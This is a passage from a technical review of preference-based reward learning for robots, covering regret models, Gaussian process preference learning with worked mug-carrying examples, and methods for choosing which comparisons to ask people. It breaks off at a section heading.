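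To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people on Mechanical Turk a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. The fifty people who passed a check of their understanding gave 1,812 preferences. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the segment whose final position improved more on its starting one. The average prediction error, the same kind of loss used to train reward models, was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret.

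Regret is the better model here, but it leaves much of what people chose unexplained. Its loss of 0.57 is roughly what a model would get by giving each actual answer a probability of 57 per cent. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the other model. With 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually did slightly better.

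Regret is harder to use because it depends on optimal values, and calculating these exactly would mean solving the whole task again each time the reward model changed. Knox and colleagues avoided this by approximating regret from a set of policies they had computed beforehand, which is manageable on a 10 × 10 grid. Their model also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely in a task the teacher doesn't know well.

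A designer might model people's preferences with summed reward when people are really judging regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines this mistake, which makes the "reward" that the program learns an estimate of the optimal advantage. Maximising an exact estimate does no harm, because the best action in each state earns 0 and every other action loses points, as with a perfect potential. But the arm loses only 1 point per step by standing still, so if training raised all these values by 2, the arm would earn 1 point per step by standing still and never delivering the mug.

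### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Comparing the summed rewards of equally long clips can't rule out a constant shift in the reward for every step. If every step earns +1 instead of −1, the totals for both two-step clips go from −2 to +2, so the gap is still zero and every predicted answer stays the same. But the arm now stays away from the table instead of hurrying to it. The shift is harmless only if every run has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to each run's total.

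Christiano and colleagues gave their tasks no ending that the agent could detect, mainly because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals part of the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem with constants may also be a reason why researchers commonly fix the length of episodes.

Teachers who never make mistakes create another ambiguity, because their comparisons of outcomes show which is better but not by how much. An agent facing risks needs to know both. Suppose the arm can choose a safe route worth 0 points or a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. An error-free teacher prefers winning to the safe route and the safe route to losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 points on average with a prize of 9 and +0.5 with a prize of 11, so the arm should take the safe route in the first case and the gamble in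 the second.

A teacher's inconsistency can in principle reveal how much the rewards of two outcomes differ. This works well for small differences, but large ones may take far too many questions to measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were worth 9 more, and about once in 60,000 if it were worth 11 more.

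The discount factor also can't be learned from comparisons of single-step segments, because there are no later rewards to discount. Multiplying every reward by the same number above 1 has the same effect on the comparisons as making the teacher more consistent, but this ambiguity is harmless.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret avoids the harmful ambiguities. If people judged by regret and compared every possible pair of segments infinitely often, their answers would determine the set of best policies. They would still not determine the reward, since some changes to it, such as adding a potential-based bonus, leave every regret the same. This remaining ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect which policies are best.

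### Learning a policy without a reward model

If the aim is a good policy, a program can skip the reward and fit the policy to the preferences directly. Cai and colleagues did this with the simulated car that learned from takeovers. Each takeover gave them a state s, a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻, and they trained the policy π to minimise

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s)),

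where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) and β sets how strongly the policy responds. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log π in place of the reward. With β = 1, the predicted chance of the person's choice is simply π(a⁺) / [π(a⁺) + π(a⁻)]. If the policy brakes with probability 0.4 and swerves with probability 0.1, the prediction is 80 per cent in favour of braking.

Under the regret model, the log-probabilities correspond to advantages. If a policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp A(s, a), the difference between two actions' log-probabilities equals the difference between their advantages, so fitting the policy is the same as fitting advantages. Direct preference optimisation, a method for language models, also trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

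The loss depends only on the ratio between the two actions' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 also predict an 80 per cent preference for the first action, but they leave 95 per cent of the probability for actions that nobody has judged. Cai and colleagues add a second term that trains the policy to copy what the person did. Another drawback of fitting a policy directly to preferences is that it provides no way to score new attempts. Christiano and colleagues' agents could practise for so long on so few answers because a reward model can score behaviour that no person has seen.

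*OHP-RL* (2026) also treats takeovers as preferences, but uses them to guide a reinforcement learner that has its own sparse reward. One of its three tasks on a real robot arm is to approach a bell from above and press it safely.

### Asking for the reasons

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one run, it uses its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People asked which run is better overall have to weigh hygiene against dropped toast, and may not weigh them the same way twice. The paper's method lets people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or care, and say which run was better on each.

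The reward model is given both the run and the name of a quality, so it can give the same run a high reward for speed and a low one for hygiene. The policy then learns to produce behaviour with given scores, and a user asks for high scores on the qualities they want. On four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, this method performed an average of 38 percentage points better than the next best method, with 20 test runs for each.

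Some of the benefit of asking about separate qualities could come from having more answers. In the toast task, 295 pairs of runs produced over 1,477 comparisons, about five per pair. Torne and colleagues checked this in simulation by giving the single-preference method an equal number of comparisons. On a task of putting objects in the right containers, the single-preference method succeeded 79 per cent of the time and the separate-qualities method 84 per cent, with overlapping margins of error.

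The difference was much clearer when the robot had to combine two lessons. Its examples showed fast placements on a left-hand peg and slow ones on a right-hand peg, and only the policy trained on separate qualities learned to make fast placements on the right-hand peg.

People can sometimes give useful scores. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes, and had one expert rate the thickness of the peel twice a second and the quality of each whole stroke. Training on these ratings improved performance by up to 40 per cent, although each comparison used only five trials. Using a single judge with a written scale avoids most of the inconsistency that makes scores unreliable, but the robot learns one person's idea of a good peel.

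### Comparisons by a machine

Some researchers now replace the person with a vision-language model, which processes images and text. Torne and colleagues describe systems that use such a model to judge which of two behaviours is better, sometimes one sub-step at a time. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to individual users, cites work by Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues that uses these models to reduce the feedback a teacher must give.

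A model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, but its judgments rely on a description of the task. It may recognise that the toast has landed on the plate but not that this user prefers dropped toast to toast the gripper has touched. The language model in FLEX had the same weakness with personal or unusual preferences. A model is also likely to repeat its errors. If it misreads a camera angle once, it will probably misread it in every similar pair, and a robot hand that only seems to grasp could mislead it as easily as it misled people.

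People also change what they look for as the agent improves. While Torne and colleagues' robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first judged whether each fold happened. Once the robot folded reliably, the annotator compared wrinkles and alignment. A vision-language model given a fixed question about folding would have provided little useful feedback by then, unless someone rewrote the question.

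## Learning a person's preferences with Gaussian processes

Christiano and colleagues' reward models needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons for each task. Someone who wants to tell a robot arm how high to carry a mug might be willing to make only twenty. If a few numbers, such as height and speed, are enough to describe the options, a Gaussian process can often learn something useful from twenty answers. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

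A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here, the function f gives the person's utility for each option, an unobserved number for how much they like it. The utilities of any finite set of options have a joint Gaussian distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities. The designer specifies a mean for each option, usually zero, and a covariance for each pair, which measures how much the two utilities vary together. Carrying heights of 20 and 21 centimetres would have a high covariance, so evidence that the person likes one is also evidence that they like the other. Heights of 20 and 100 centimetres would have a covariance near zero, so evidence about one provides almost no information about the other. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the options the person has compared.

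*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary person, Alice, who compares home temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. After 19 comparisons, none of which included 18 °C, the model couldn't predict whether Alice would prefer 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40, it gave a probability of almost 1 that she would, although she had never compared the two directly.

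### From answers to utilities

Most later methods build on the model that Chu and Ghahramani (2005) introduced in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. It starts with a prior, meaning what the model assumes before the person answers anything. Every option has an expected utility of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of two options comes from a formula called the kernel:

K(x, x′) = exp(−½κ‖x − x′‖²).

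Here x and x′ are the lists of numbers that describe two options, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them, and κ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. If the options are carrying heights in centimetres and κ is 0.0035, heights 20 centimetres apart have a covariance of 0.5, and those 40 centimetres apart have a covariance of 0.06. A larger κ allows the utility to rise and fall over shorter distances.

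The next step connects utilities to answers. Chu and Ghahramani assume that the person's impression of each option is its true utility plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and that the person picks whichever option makes the better impression. The two errors together have a variance of 2σ², so the probability that the person prefers v to u is

P(v ≻ u) = Φ([f(v) − f(u)] / (√2 σ)).

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. With σ = 0.5, a utility gap of 1 gives a probability of Φ(1.41), or 92 per cent. Statisticians call this the probit model. It closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model but assigns even lower probability to wrong answers about obvious pairs, so a careless mistake has more influence on the estimates.

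Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the person's answers. The program looks for the most probable utilities, which are the ones that minimise

S(f) = −Σ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f,

where zₖ is the number inside Φ for the k-th answer, the sum runs over all the answers, and K is the matrix of covariances between the options. The first term is large if the utilities make the person's answers improbable. The second is large if the utilities are far from zero or differ sharply between similar options. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, which means that it has a single valley, so a program that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a second-best answer. Training a neural network offers no such guarantee.

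### One comparison by hand

Suppose a person watches the arm carry the mug at 20 and at 40 centimetres and prefers 20. Both utilities have a prior variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5 and the noise is 0.5. The gap between them, d, therefore has a prior variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and √2 × 0.5 is 0.71. The function to minimise becomes

S = −ln Φ(d / 0.71) + d²/2.

At a gap of 0, S is 0.69. At a gap of 1 it is 0.58, because a gap that large fits the answer well but is less probable under the prior. S is lowest, at about 0.40, when the gap is 0.54. The two heights started out with equal utilities, so the model splits the gap evenly and gives 20 centimetres a utility of +0.27 and 40 centimetres a utility of −0.27.

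Other gaps are still plausible. Chu and Ghahramani represent the remaining uncertainty with the Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve at the minimum of S and takes its width from how sharply S curves there. The prior contributes 1 to the curvature and the answer contributes 0.88, so the variance of the gap is 1 / 1.88 = 0.53, about half what it was. To predict whether the person would choose 20 centimetres again, the model adds the noise in the new answer, 2σ² = 0.5:

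Φ(0.54 / √(0.53 + 0.5)) = Φ(0.53) = 70 per cent.

A model that treated 0.54 as the exact gap would give 78 per cent, which is too confident after one answer.

An untried height x inherits part of the gap, depending on how similar it is to each of the two heights that the person saw. In this example, its predicted utility is

0.54 × [K(x, 20) − K(x, 40)].

| Carrying height | Predicted utility | Chance that the person prefers it to 40 cm |
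|---|---|---|
| 10 cm (untried) | +0.34 | 69% |
| 20 cm (preferred) | +0.27 | 70% |
| 30 cm (untried) | 0.00 | 63% |
| 40 cm (rejected) | −0.27 | – |
| 80 cm (untried) | −0.03 | 56% |

The highest prediction is for 10 centimetres, which nobody has tried, because it is close to the preferred height and far from the rejected one. But this prediction is more uncertain, so 10 centimetres is slightly less likely than 20 to beat 40. The prediction for 80 centimetres is less sensible. A person who finds 40 centimetres too high would probably dislike 80 even more, but the kernel represents only similarity, not trends, so the model treats 80 centimetres as nearly unknown and rates it above 40. Correcting this would take at least one comparison with a greater height.

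### Choosing the kernel width and the noise

The values of κ and σ in the example were arbitrary. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values that maximise the evidence, which is the probability of the person's answers averaged over all the utilities that the prior allows. They approximate it from the minimum of S and the curvature of S there.

A single comparison can't help choose κ and σ, because both options are equally likely to win beforehand, whatever the two values are. The exact evidence is always 0.5, and the Laplace formula gives 0.49 in the example. Repeating the question is more informative. If the person chooses 20 centimetres both times, the evidence is 0.37 with a noise of 0.5 and 0.27 with a noise of 2, so the program would favour the smaller noise. If they choose 20 and then change their mind, the evidence is 0.13 with the smaller noise and 0.23 with the larger, so the program would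 favour the larger. The spacing of the answers gives similar information about κ, because a person whose preferences reverse over a few centimetres needs a larger κ than one whose preferences change gradually.

A more flexible kernel has a separate κ for each feature, so the program can learn that the mug's height matters and its sideways position doesn't. But the program then has to estimate every κ, and a small set of answers can be too little data for that.

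### The test against support vector machines

Chu and Ghahramani compared their method with one based on support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. The support vector method turned each comparison into two training examples, one for each class. The five data sets contained items with numerical values, such as Boston house prices, and a program marked the item with the higher value in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained both methods on randomly chosen pairs, tested them on 20,000 others and repeated this 20 times. The last three columns show the percentage of test pairs that each method got wrong.

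| Data set | Features | Training pairs | Support vector machine | Gaussian process, one κ | Gaussian process, one κ per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 27 | 100 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Triazines | 60 | 300 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| Machine CPU | 6 | 500 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 700 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Abalone | 10 | 1,000 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

The Gaussian process with a single κ made fewer errors on all five data sets. The difference was statistically significant for triazines, machine CPU and abalone. Using separate κs gave better results on house prices but worse results on pyrimidines, where 27 κs had to be estimated from 100 pairs.

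The method can learn a curved utility from a few hundred pairs, but these results don't show how well it copes with people, because the program's preferences never contradicted each other. In a test closer to human judgement, on 201 documents that experts had graded for relevance to a search, the two methods did about equally well.

### Computing time and the lopsided posterior

The calculations use a matrix with one row for each distinct option, and their running time grows with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the number of options makes them take about eight times as long. More comparisons among the same options add almost no time, whereas the support vector machine's running time grew roughly as the number of comparisons to the power of 2.2. Cubic growth hardly matters when one person is comparing a few dozen carrying heights.

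Larger problems need a shortcut, such as replacing the set of options with a smaller set of representative "inducing points". Benavoli used 800 of them to learn from 2.68 million comparisons derived from 50 people's film ratings. The model predicted 90 per cent of preferences in the test set correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a standard recommendation method. Some of that gain may come from the viewers' personal details, such as age and profession, which the other method didn't use.

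The Laplace approximation also introduces an error. Once a person has chosen 20 centimetres over 40, a large gap in favour of 40 is very unlikely, but a large gap in favour of 20 is still possible. The true distribution is lopsided, so a symmetrical bell curve centred on its peak puts the average too low. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for the average after one comparison. In the mug example, it gives an average gap of 0.65 instead of 0.54 and raises the prediction for 10 centimetres from 0.34 to 0.41. The exact chance that the person picks 20 centimetres again is 73 per cent, against 70 under the approximation, so the error is small here.

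The Laplace approximation can do more harm when there are many answers. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) prove in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* that the exact distribution is a skew Gaussian process, and they conclude that the Laplace approximation is usually very poor. In *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), the same researchers used 45 comparisons among 25 points and found that both the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation were inaccurate. Expectation propagation approximately matches the distribution's average and spread instead of its peak. It usually does better than Laplace at sorting items into two classes, according to *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020).

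Benavoli and colleagues avoid the approximation by drawing samples from the exact distribution. When they used this method to search for the best option, it needed fewer comparisons and less computing time than the Laplace version. However, the exact calculation uses a matrix with a row for every comparison, so it loses Chu and Ghahramani's saving when a person compares the same few options many times.

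The Laplace approximation is still common. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) use it in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, and *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) presents it and sampling as alternatives.

### Too many features

The kernel multiplies similarities across features, so options that differ a little in many ways count as very different. In the mug example, two heights 10 centimetres apart have a covariance of 0.84. If two options differ by an equivalent amount on six features, their covariance is 0.84⁶ = 0.35. With 33 features it is 0.003, so comparing two options gives almost no information about any others.

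Menn and colleagues deal with this by searching close to the best option found so far instead of across the whole range. They tested this on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, whose policy had 33 adjustable numbers, and a two-legged walker, whose policy had 102. One of their local methods found the best final policies for both. But each search started from the best of 165 random policies for Hopper and 510 for the walker, then ran for another 330 or 1,020 rounds. Without a promising starting point, the local methods were less reliable. A program supplied all the preferences. Few people would answer that many questions, so at this size the Gaussian process loses its main advantage, which is learning from few answers.

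Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *BO4Mob* (2025), a set of test problems from city traffic, reports that Gaussian processes start to struggle at roughly 20 variables. It also cites recent studies in which ordinary methods remained competitive with thousands of variables, provided that the designer scaled the prior properly. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 variables by using a linear kernel, which assumes that the output is just a weighted sum of the inputs. These results come from numerical measurements, which carry much more information than a choice between two options, so it's unclear whether the same methods would work with preferences.

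### Ties, shared errors and conflicting aims

In Chu and Ghahramani's model, a person has one utility function and makes independent random errors. Benavoli's tutorial describes several ways these assumptions can be wrong and, for each one, changes the link between utilities and answers while keeping a Gaussian process prior.

People often can't tell similar options apart. In a model based on work by the psychologist Duncan Luce, a person prefers x to y only if x's utility is higher by more than a threshold δ, and reports no noticeable difference if the two utilities are closer than that. Someone can therefore see no difference between 20 and 22 centimetres, or between 22 and 24, but still prefer 20 to 24, which would be impossible if people compared utilities exactly. Ties also help the model learn. When Alice could report them, 17 preferences and 2 ties were enough for the model to predict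 with high probability that she would prefer 20 °C to 18 °C, whereas 19 forced choices had not been enough to settle this.

Errors can also be shared between answers. If the robot's only recording of the 20-centimetre carry includes a wobble, the wobble counts against that height in every comparison that uses the recording. Ten such answers are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Benavoli simulated a similar case in which draughts disturbed Alice's impression of each temperature. With 80 comparisons, a model that assumed independent errors fitted the disturbances as if they were real preferences and greatly understated the uncertainty in the result. A model with one shared error for each temperature avoided this. Assuming independent errors is therefore riskiest when a designer repeatedly shows people the same few clips.

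A person may also have several aims that conflict. Benavoli's model represents these as several hidden utilities, and one option clearly beats another only if it is better on all of them. In one test, a student picked the best of three ellipses at a time, judging them by how round they were and how well they lined up with the horizontal and vertical. The student could pick more than one if the criteria conflicted. After training on most of the 160 answers, the model correctly classified 84 per cent of the ellipses in the remaining answers as picked or rejected. Most of its errors involved ellipses nearly identical on both criteria. Torne and colleagues, in their work with the toast-serving robot, asked people to name the qualities they cared about. Benavoli's model infers the qualities from choices alone but can't name them, so a user couldn't ask it for more of one.

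Some people may have circular preferences, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. A Gaussian process can represent these by scoring pairs directly instead of giving each option a utility. Benavoli advises against assuming circular preferences by default, because noise, thresholds or conflicting aims usually explain apparent circles better. A model that allows circles also loses the useful inference that someone who prefers a to b and b to c prefers a to c.

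Recent work combines comparisons with other kinds of evidence. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga's 2020 model can also learn from reports that an option failed outright, which is useful if the arm drops the mug at some carrying speed before anyone can judge the motion. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* uses measurements alongside people's comparisons to tune a machine's controller.

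*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) is about adjusting a wearable robot to its user. The user can compare two settings, declare a tie, or rate a single setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. When two settings get different ratings, the program treats this as another comparison, without asking further questions. It compares only settings that the user tried in the same walking conditions, so the answers show which setting is better in each condition, but not directly whether the user is happier in one condition than in another.

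### Gaussian process or neural network

Benavoli argues for Gaussian processes partly because they have few numbers to tune, often one width per feature and a scale, and their complexity grows with the number of answers. The designer also doesn't have to choose the shape of the utility function in advance, which a weighted sum of features requires. In data on travel between Montreal and Toronto, a Gaussian process that allowed the utility function to curve predicted 90 per cent of people's choices between train, plane, bus and car, compared with 84 per cent for a weighted sum of features such as cost and journey time.

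The other reason to use a Gaussian process is that it estimates uncertainty in the same calculation that predicts utility, which makes it well suited to choosing the next question. With a single network, a designer can't tell whether a predicted utility of zero means that the person is indifferent or that nobody has asked. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and looked for disagreement between them. A Gaussian process's estimate still depends on its assumptions, and Benavoli's example with draughts shows that the estimate can be far too small.

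A neural network is the better choice when there are thousands of answers, or when nobody can reduce the options to a short list of numbers. Gaussian processes can handle images, but the ellipse images were only 25 pixels across. Switching to a network doesn't automatically solve the problem of having many features. *OPBO* (2025), which makes the switch for that reason, notes that earlier attempts often learned slowly and still needed many samples. Neither kind of model is easy for a person to inspect, and *DT-PBO* (2025) instead proposes a decision tree, which represents preferences as a series of simple tests.

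The choice also depends on what the utility is for. Christiano and colleagues' network scores every step of a behaviour, so an agent can use the scores to learn a policy with thousands of parameters. The Gaussian process in the mug example scores a whole carry by its height alone. It can find a good height from a handful of answers, but the arm can't learn how to carry a mug from its scores.

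## Choosing which comparison to ask for

When a person will answer only twenty questions about how a robot arm should carry a mug, each question needs to be informative. The best pair of options to show them next depends on how the robot will use the answers. If it only needs to find the person's favourite carrying height, it can soon stop asking about heights they clearly dislike. If it has to trade height against speed and distance from a laptop on new routes, it also needs to know how bad the disliked options are.

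### Finding a favourite

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, built a tool for artists who can recognise the surface they want but don't know which settings produce it. The tool shows two rendered images, the artist clicks on the better one, and a Gaussian process estimates the artist's utility for every combination of settings. In their user study, one image was always the current favourite. The tool chose the other by its expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which its utility would exceed the favourite's, with any shortfall counted as zero. If an option has a predicted utility μ with standard deviation s, and the favourite's predicted utility is μ*, the expected improvement is

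(μ − μ*)Φ(d) + sφ(d), where d = (μ − μ*) / s.

Φ is again the normal distribution function, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

Suppose the favourite carrying height has a predicted utility of 1. A height close to it has a predicted utility of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives an expected improvement of 0.076. A height of 80 centimetres has a predicted utility of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.029. The rule therefore picks the nearby height, while a program that chose the height with the largest standard deviation would pick 80 centimetres.

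Five people used the tool to find a target image among 38 materials, with 50 trials for each way of choosing. They needed 8.56 clicks on average with expected improvement, 17.87 when the tool chose the most uncertain settings, and 18.40 when it spread its choices randomly over the range. Brochu and colleagues suspect that the most uncertain settings did badly because they tend to lie in the corners of the range, where an answer gives little information about other settings. Matching a target is probably easier than judging by one's own taste, so real artists might need more clicks. In simulated tests with six settings, neither rule got close to the best option within 50 questions.

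### Duels and regret

Expected improvement doesn't account for what the person goes through while the program learns. A bad picture takes only a second of their time, but in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2020), people walk in every gait they compare, so a bad setting is harder on them.

Research on duelling bandits measures this loss as regret. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In a duelling bandit problem, it chooses two options at a time and learns only which one won. For each option shown, regret grows by the best option's chance of beating it, minus one half. Suppose 20 centimetres is the best height, and it beats 10 centimetres 60 per cent of the time and 40 centimetres 80 per cent of the time. Comparing 10 with 40 then adds 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4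 to the regret, comparing 20 with 40 adds 0.3, and comparing 20 with itself adds nothing.

*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) uses Thompson sampling to keep regret low. This method chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that it is the best. In the simplest version, the program counts each option's wins and losses. It then draws a plausible win rate for each option from a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as the counts grow, and picks the option with the highest draw. Against an option with 8 wins and 2 losses, one with 1 win and 1 loss gets the higher draw about 18 per cent of the time, so it is still tried fairly often. One with 1 win and 9 losses gets the higher draw only about once in 1,000 times.

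Their algorithm, Self-Sparring, uses the same rule to pick both sides of the duel. Separate counts would teach it nothing about 21 centimetres from a duel involving 20, so a second version uses a Gaussian process:

1. Draw one plausible function from the Gaussian process, given the answers so far.
2. Select the option at which that function is highest.
3. Make a fresh draw to select the other option.
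4. Show both, record the answer and update the Gaussian process.

The function serves as a utility, although strictly it represents each option's chance of being preferred to the others. At first the draws differ widely, so the pairs are varied. Later, most draws peak in the same place, and the person mostly sees options they like.

For the version that keeps separate counts, Sui and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best option and that its regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of duels. They expect a similar guarantee for the Gaussian process version but have no proof. The Gaussian process version had lower regret than two rival methods in simulations, where a program gave all the answers. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores the difficulty people can have comparing very different options. Similar options are also hard to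 compare, and the algorithm shows more of them as it settles on a favourite.

### Two kinds of even odds

To map all of a person's preferences, a program can look for the question that will reduce its uncertainty most. This reduction is the information gain, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Working out the uncertainty of a whole utility function is hard, because the function has infinitely many values. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged the calculation so that it needs only the uncertainty of the answer:

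information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the utilities were known).

If one of the two possible answers has probability p, the entropy is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose the robot shows two carries that the person likes equally. The program expects each answer half the time, so the first term is 1 bit. Knowing the person's utilities wouldn't help predict the answer, so the second term is also 1 bit and the gain is 0. Now suppose the person firmly prefers either low carries or high ones, and the program thinks both equally likely. If the robot shows one of each, the program again expects each answer half the time, so the first term is 1 bit. But anyone who knew the person's utilities could predict the answer with certainty, so the second term is 0 and the gain is 1 bit.

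A rule that picks the question with the least predictable answer can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from noise. Houlsby and colleagues found that such a rule therefore did badly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points. Their own method learned faster than random selection on sorting tasks and on three sets of preferences that a program had derived from numerical data. It sometimes chose poor questions at the start, perhaps because they had fixed the kernel's settings in advance. They suggest picking the first few questions at random.

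### Questions people can't answer

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a different measure for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space, and each answer makes some points less plausible. Their program looks for the pair of behaviours whose comparison will remove the most volume from this space. It creates these behaviours from scratch, as manoeuvres the car could perform. In simulated driving, the program learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't create new manoeuvres.

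Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the volume-removal measure. After an answer, the program multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, and it counts the lost weight as volume removed. If the two behaviours are identical, that probability is one half under every hypothesis, so every hypothesis loses half its weight. This counts as removing half the volume, even though the relative weights of the hypotheses haven't changed. No pair can score higher, so showing the same behaviour twice is always an optimal question by this measure.

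The table compares the two measures for a person who is equally likely to prefer low carries or high ones.

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first, if they like low carries | Chance of choosing the first, if they like high carries | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same carry twice | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 28 cm or 32 cm | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
| 20 cm or 60 cm | 99% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.92 bits |
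| A level mug or a tilted one | 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 0 bits |

Volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best pair usually got stuck at some other pair before it reached the useless one. The pairs it found could still be very hard to judge. In Bıyık and colleagues' example, a robot learning how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Information gain takes about as much computing and favours pairs where the robot is unsure of the answer but the person is not.

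Bıyık and colleagues tested both measures with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen with each measure, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as standard for preference learning.

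The method still relies on a model of how people choose. If the model overestimates how well someone can judge small differences, the robot will ask questions that are too hard for them.

### Batches, ties and when to stop

If the program chooses each question after the previous answer, the person has to wait while it calculates. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning* (2018) shortens the wait by choosing several questions at once, but the program then can't use the earlier answers in a batch to choose the later questions. The highest-scoring pairs may also pose nearly the same question, so a good batch has to be varied.

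Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", using a threshold δ like the one in Benavoli's tutorial. With δ = 1, a person calls two options "about equal" 46 per cent of the time when their rewards are equal, but only 2 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 5. In simulations, allowing this answer reduced the number of wrong answers. It also fixed the worst fault of volume removal, which was that showing the same behaviour twice counted as an optimal question. Choosing questions by information gain still led to faster learning.

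Bıyık and colleagues' robot subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops asking once even the best question has a negative total. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per question and the best one left would yield 0.08, the robot stops. Looking further ahead can't change this decision, because under their model later questions won't yield more on average than the best one available now. Setting the penalty is the hard part, because someone has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth.

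A bit of information may also be useless to the robot. For example, two different rewards could explain the low detour round the laptop, but learning which is right doesn't change how the arm moves until a box blocks that route. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites earlier work that shows reducing uncertainty about a reward's parameters can be the wrong goal, and proposes choosing questions by regret instead.

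### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A robot often has some demonstrations before it asks its first question, and these can mislead it. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may steer round the laptop but ignore how close the mug comes to a person. If the robot treats every part of the demonstration as deliberate, it starts with a confident but wrong estimate of how much that distance matters, and wastes its first questions correcting it.

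Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, sort the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's estimate of which features are relevant. For features that the person handled carefully, such as distance from the laptop, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For neglected features, such as distance from the person, it starts again with no assumption about the weight. For irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple, it assumes a weight near zero. Choosing comparisons by information gain then automatically favours pairs that differ in the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which features have uncertain weights and asks them to focus on those.

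In simulation, the corrected starting point improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over ordinary information gain when there were few questions. In a user study, the correction and the explanations each helped significantly, and they helped more together. But the explanations can cause errors, because the program interprets each answer as if the person had considered only one feature. If one of the robot's carrying motions also passes over the laptop and the person reacts to that, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about distance from people.

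*CRED* (2026) chooses the surroundings as well as the behaviours to compare, so a question can reveal a trade-off that would not show up in the robot's present surroundings. In a study, 25 people answered six questions per task and found CRED's questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those from the other methods tested.

### Chosen questions against random ones

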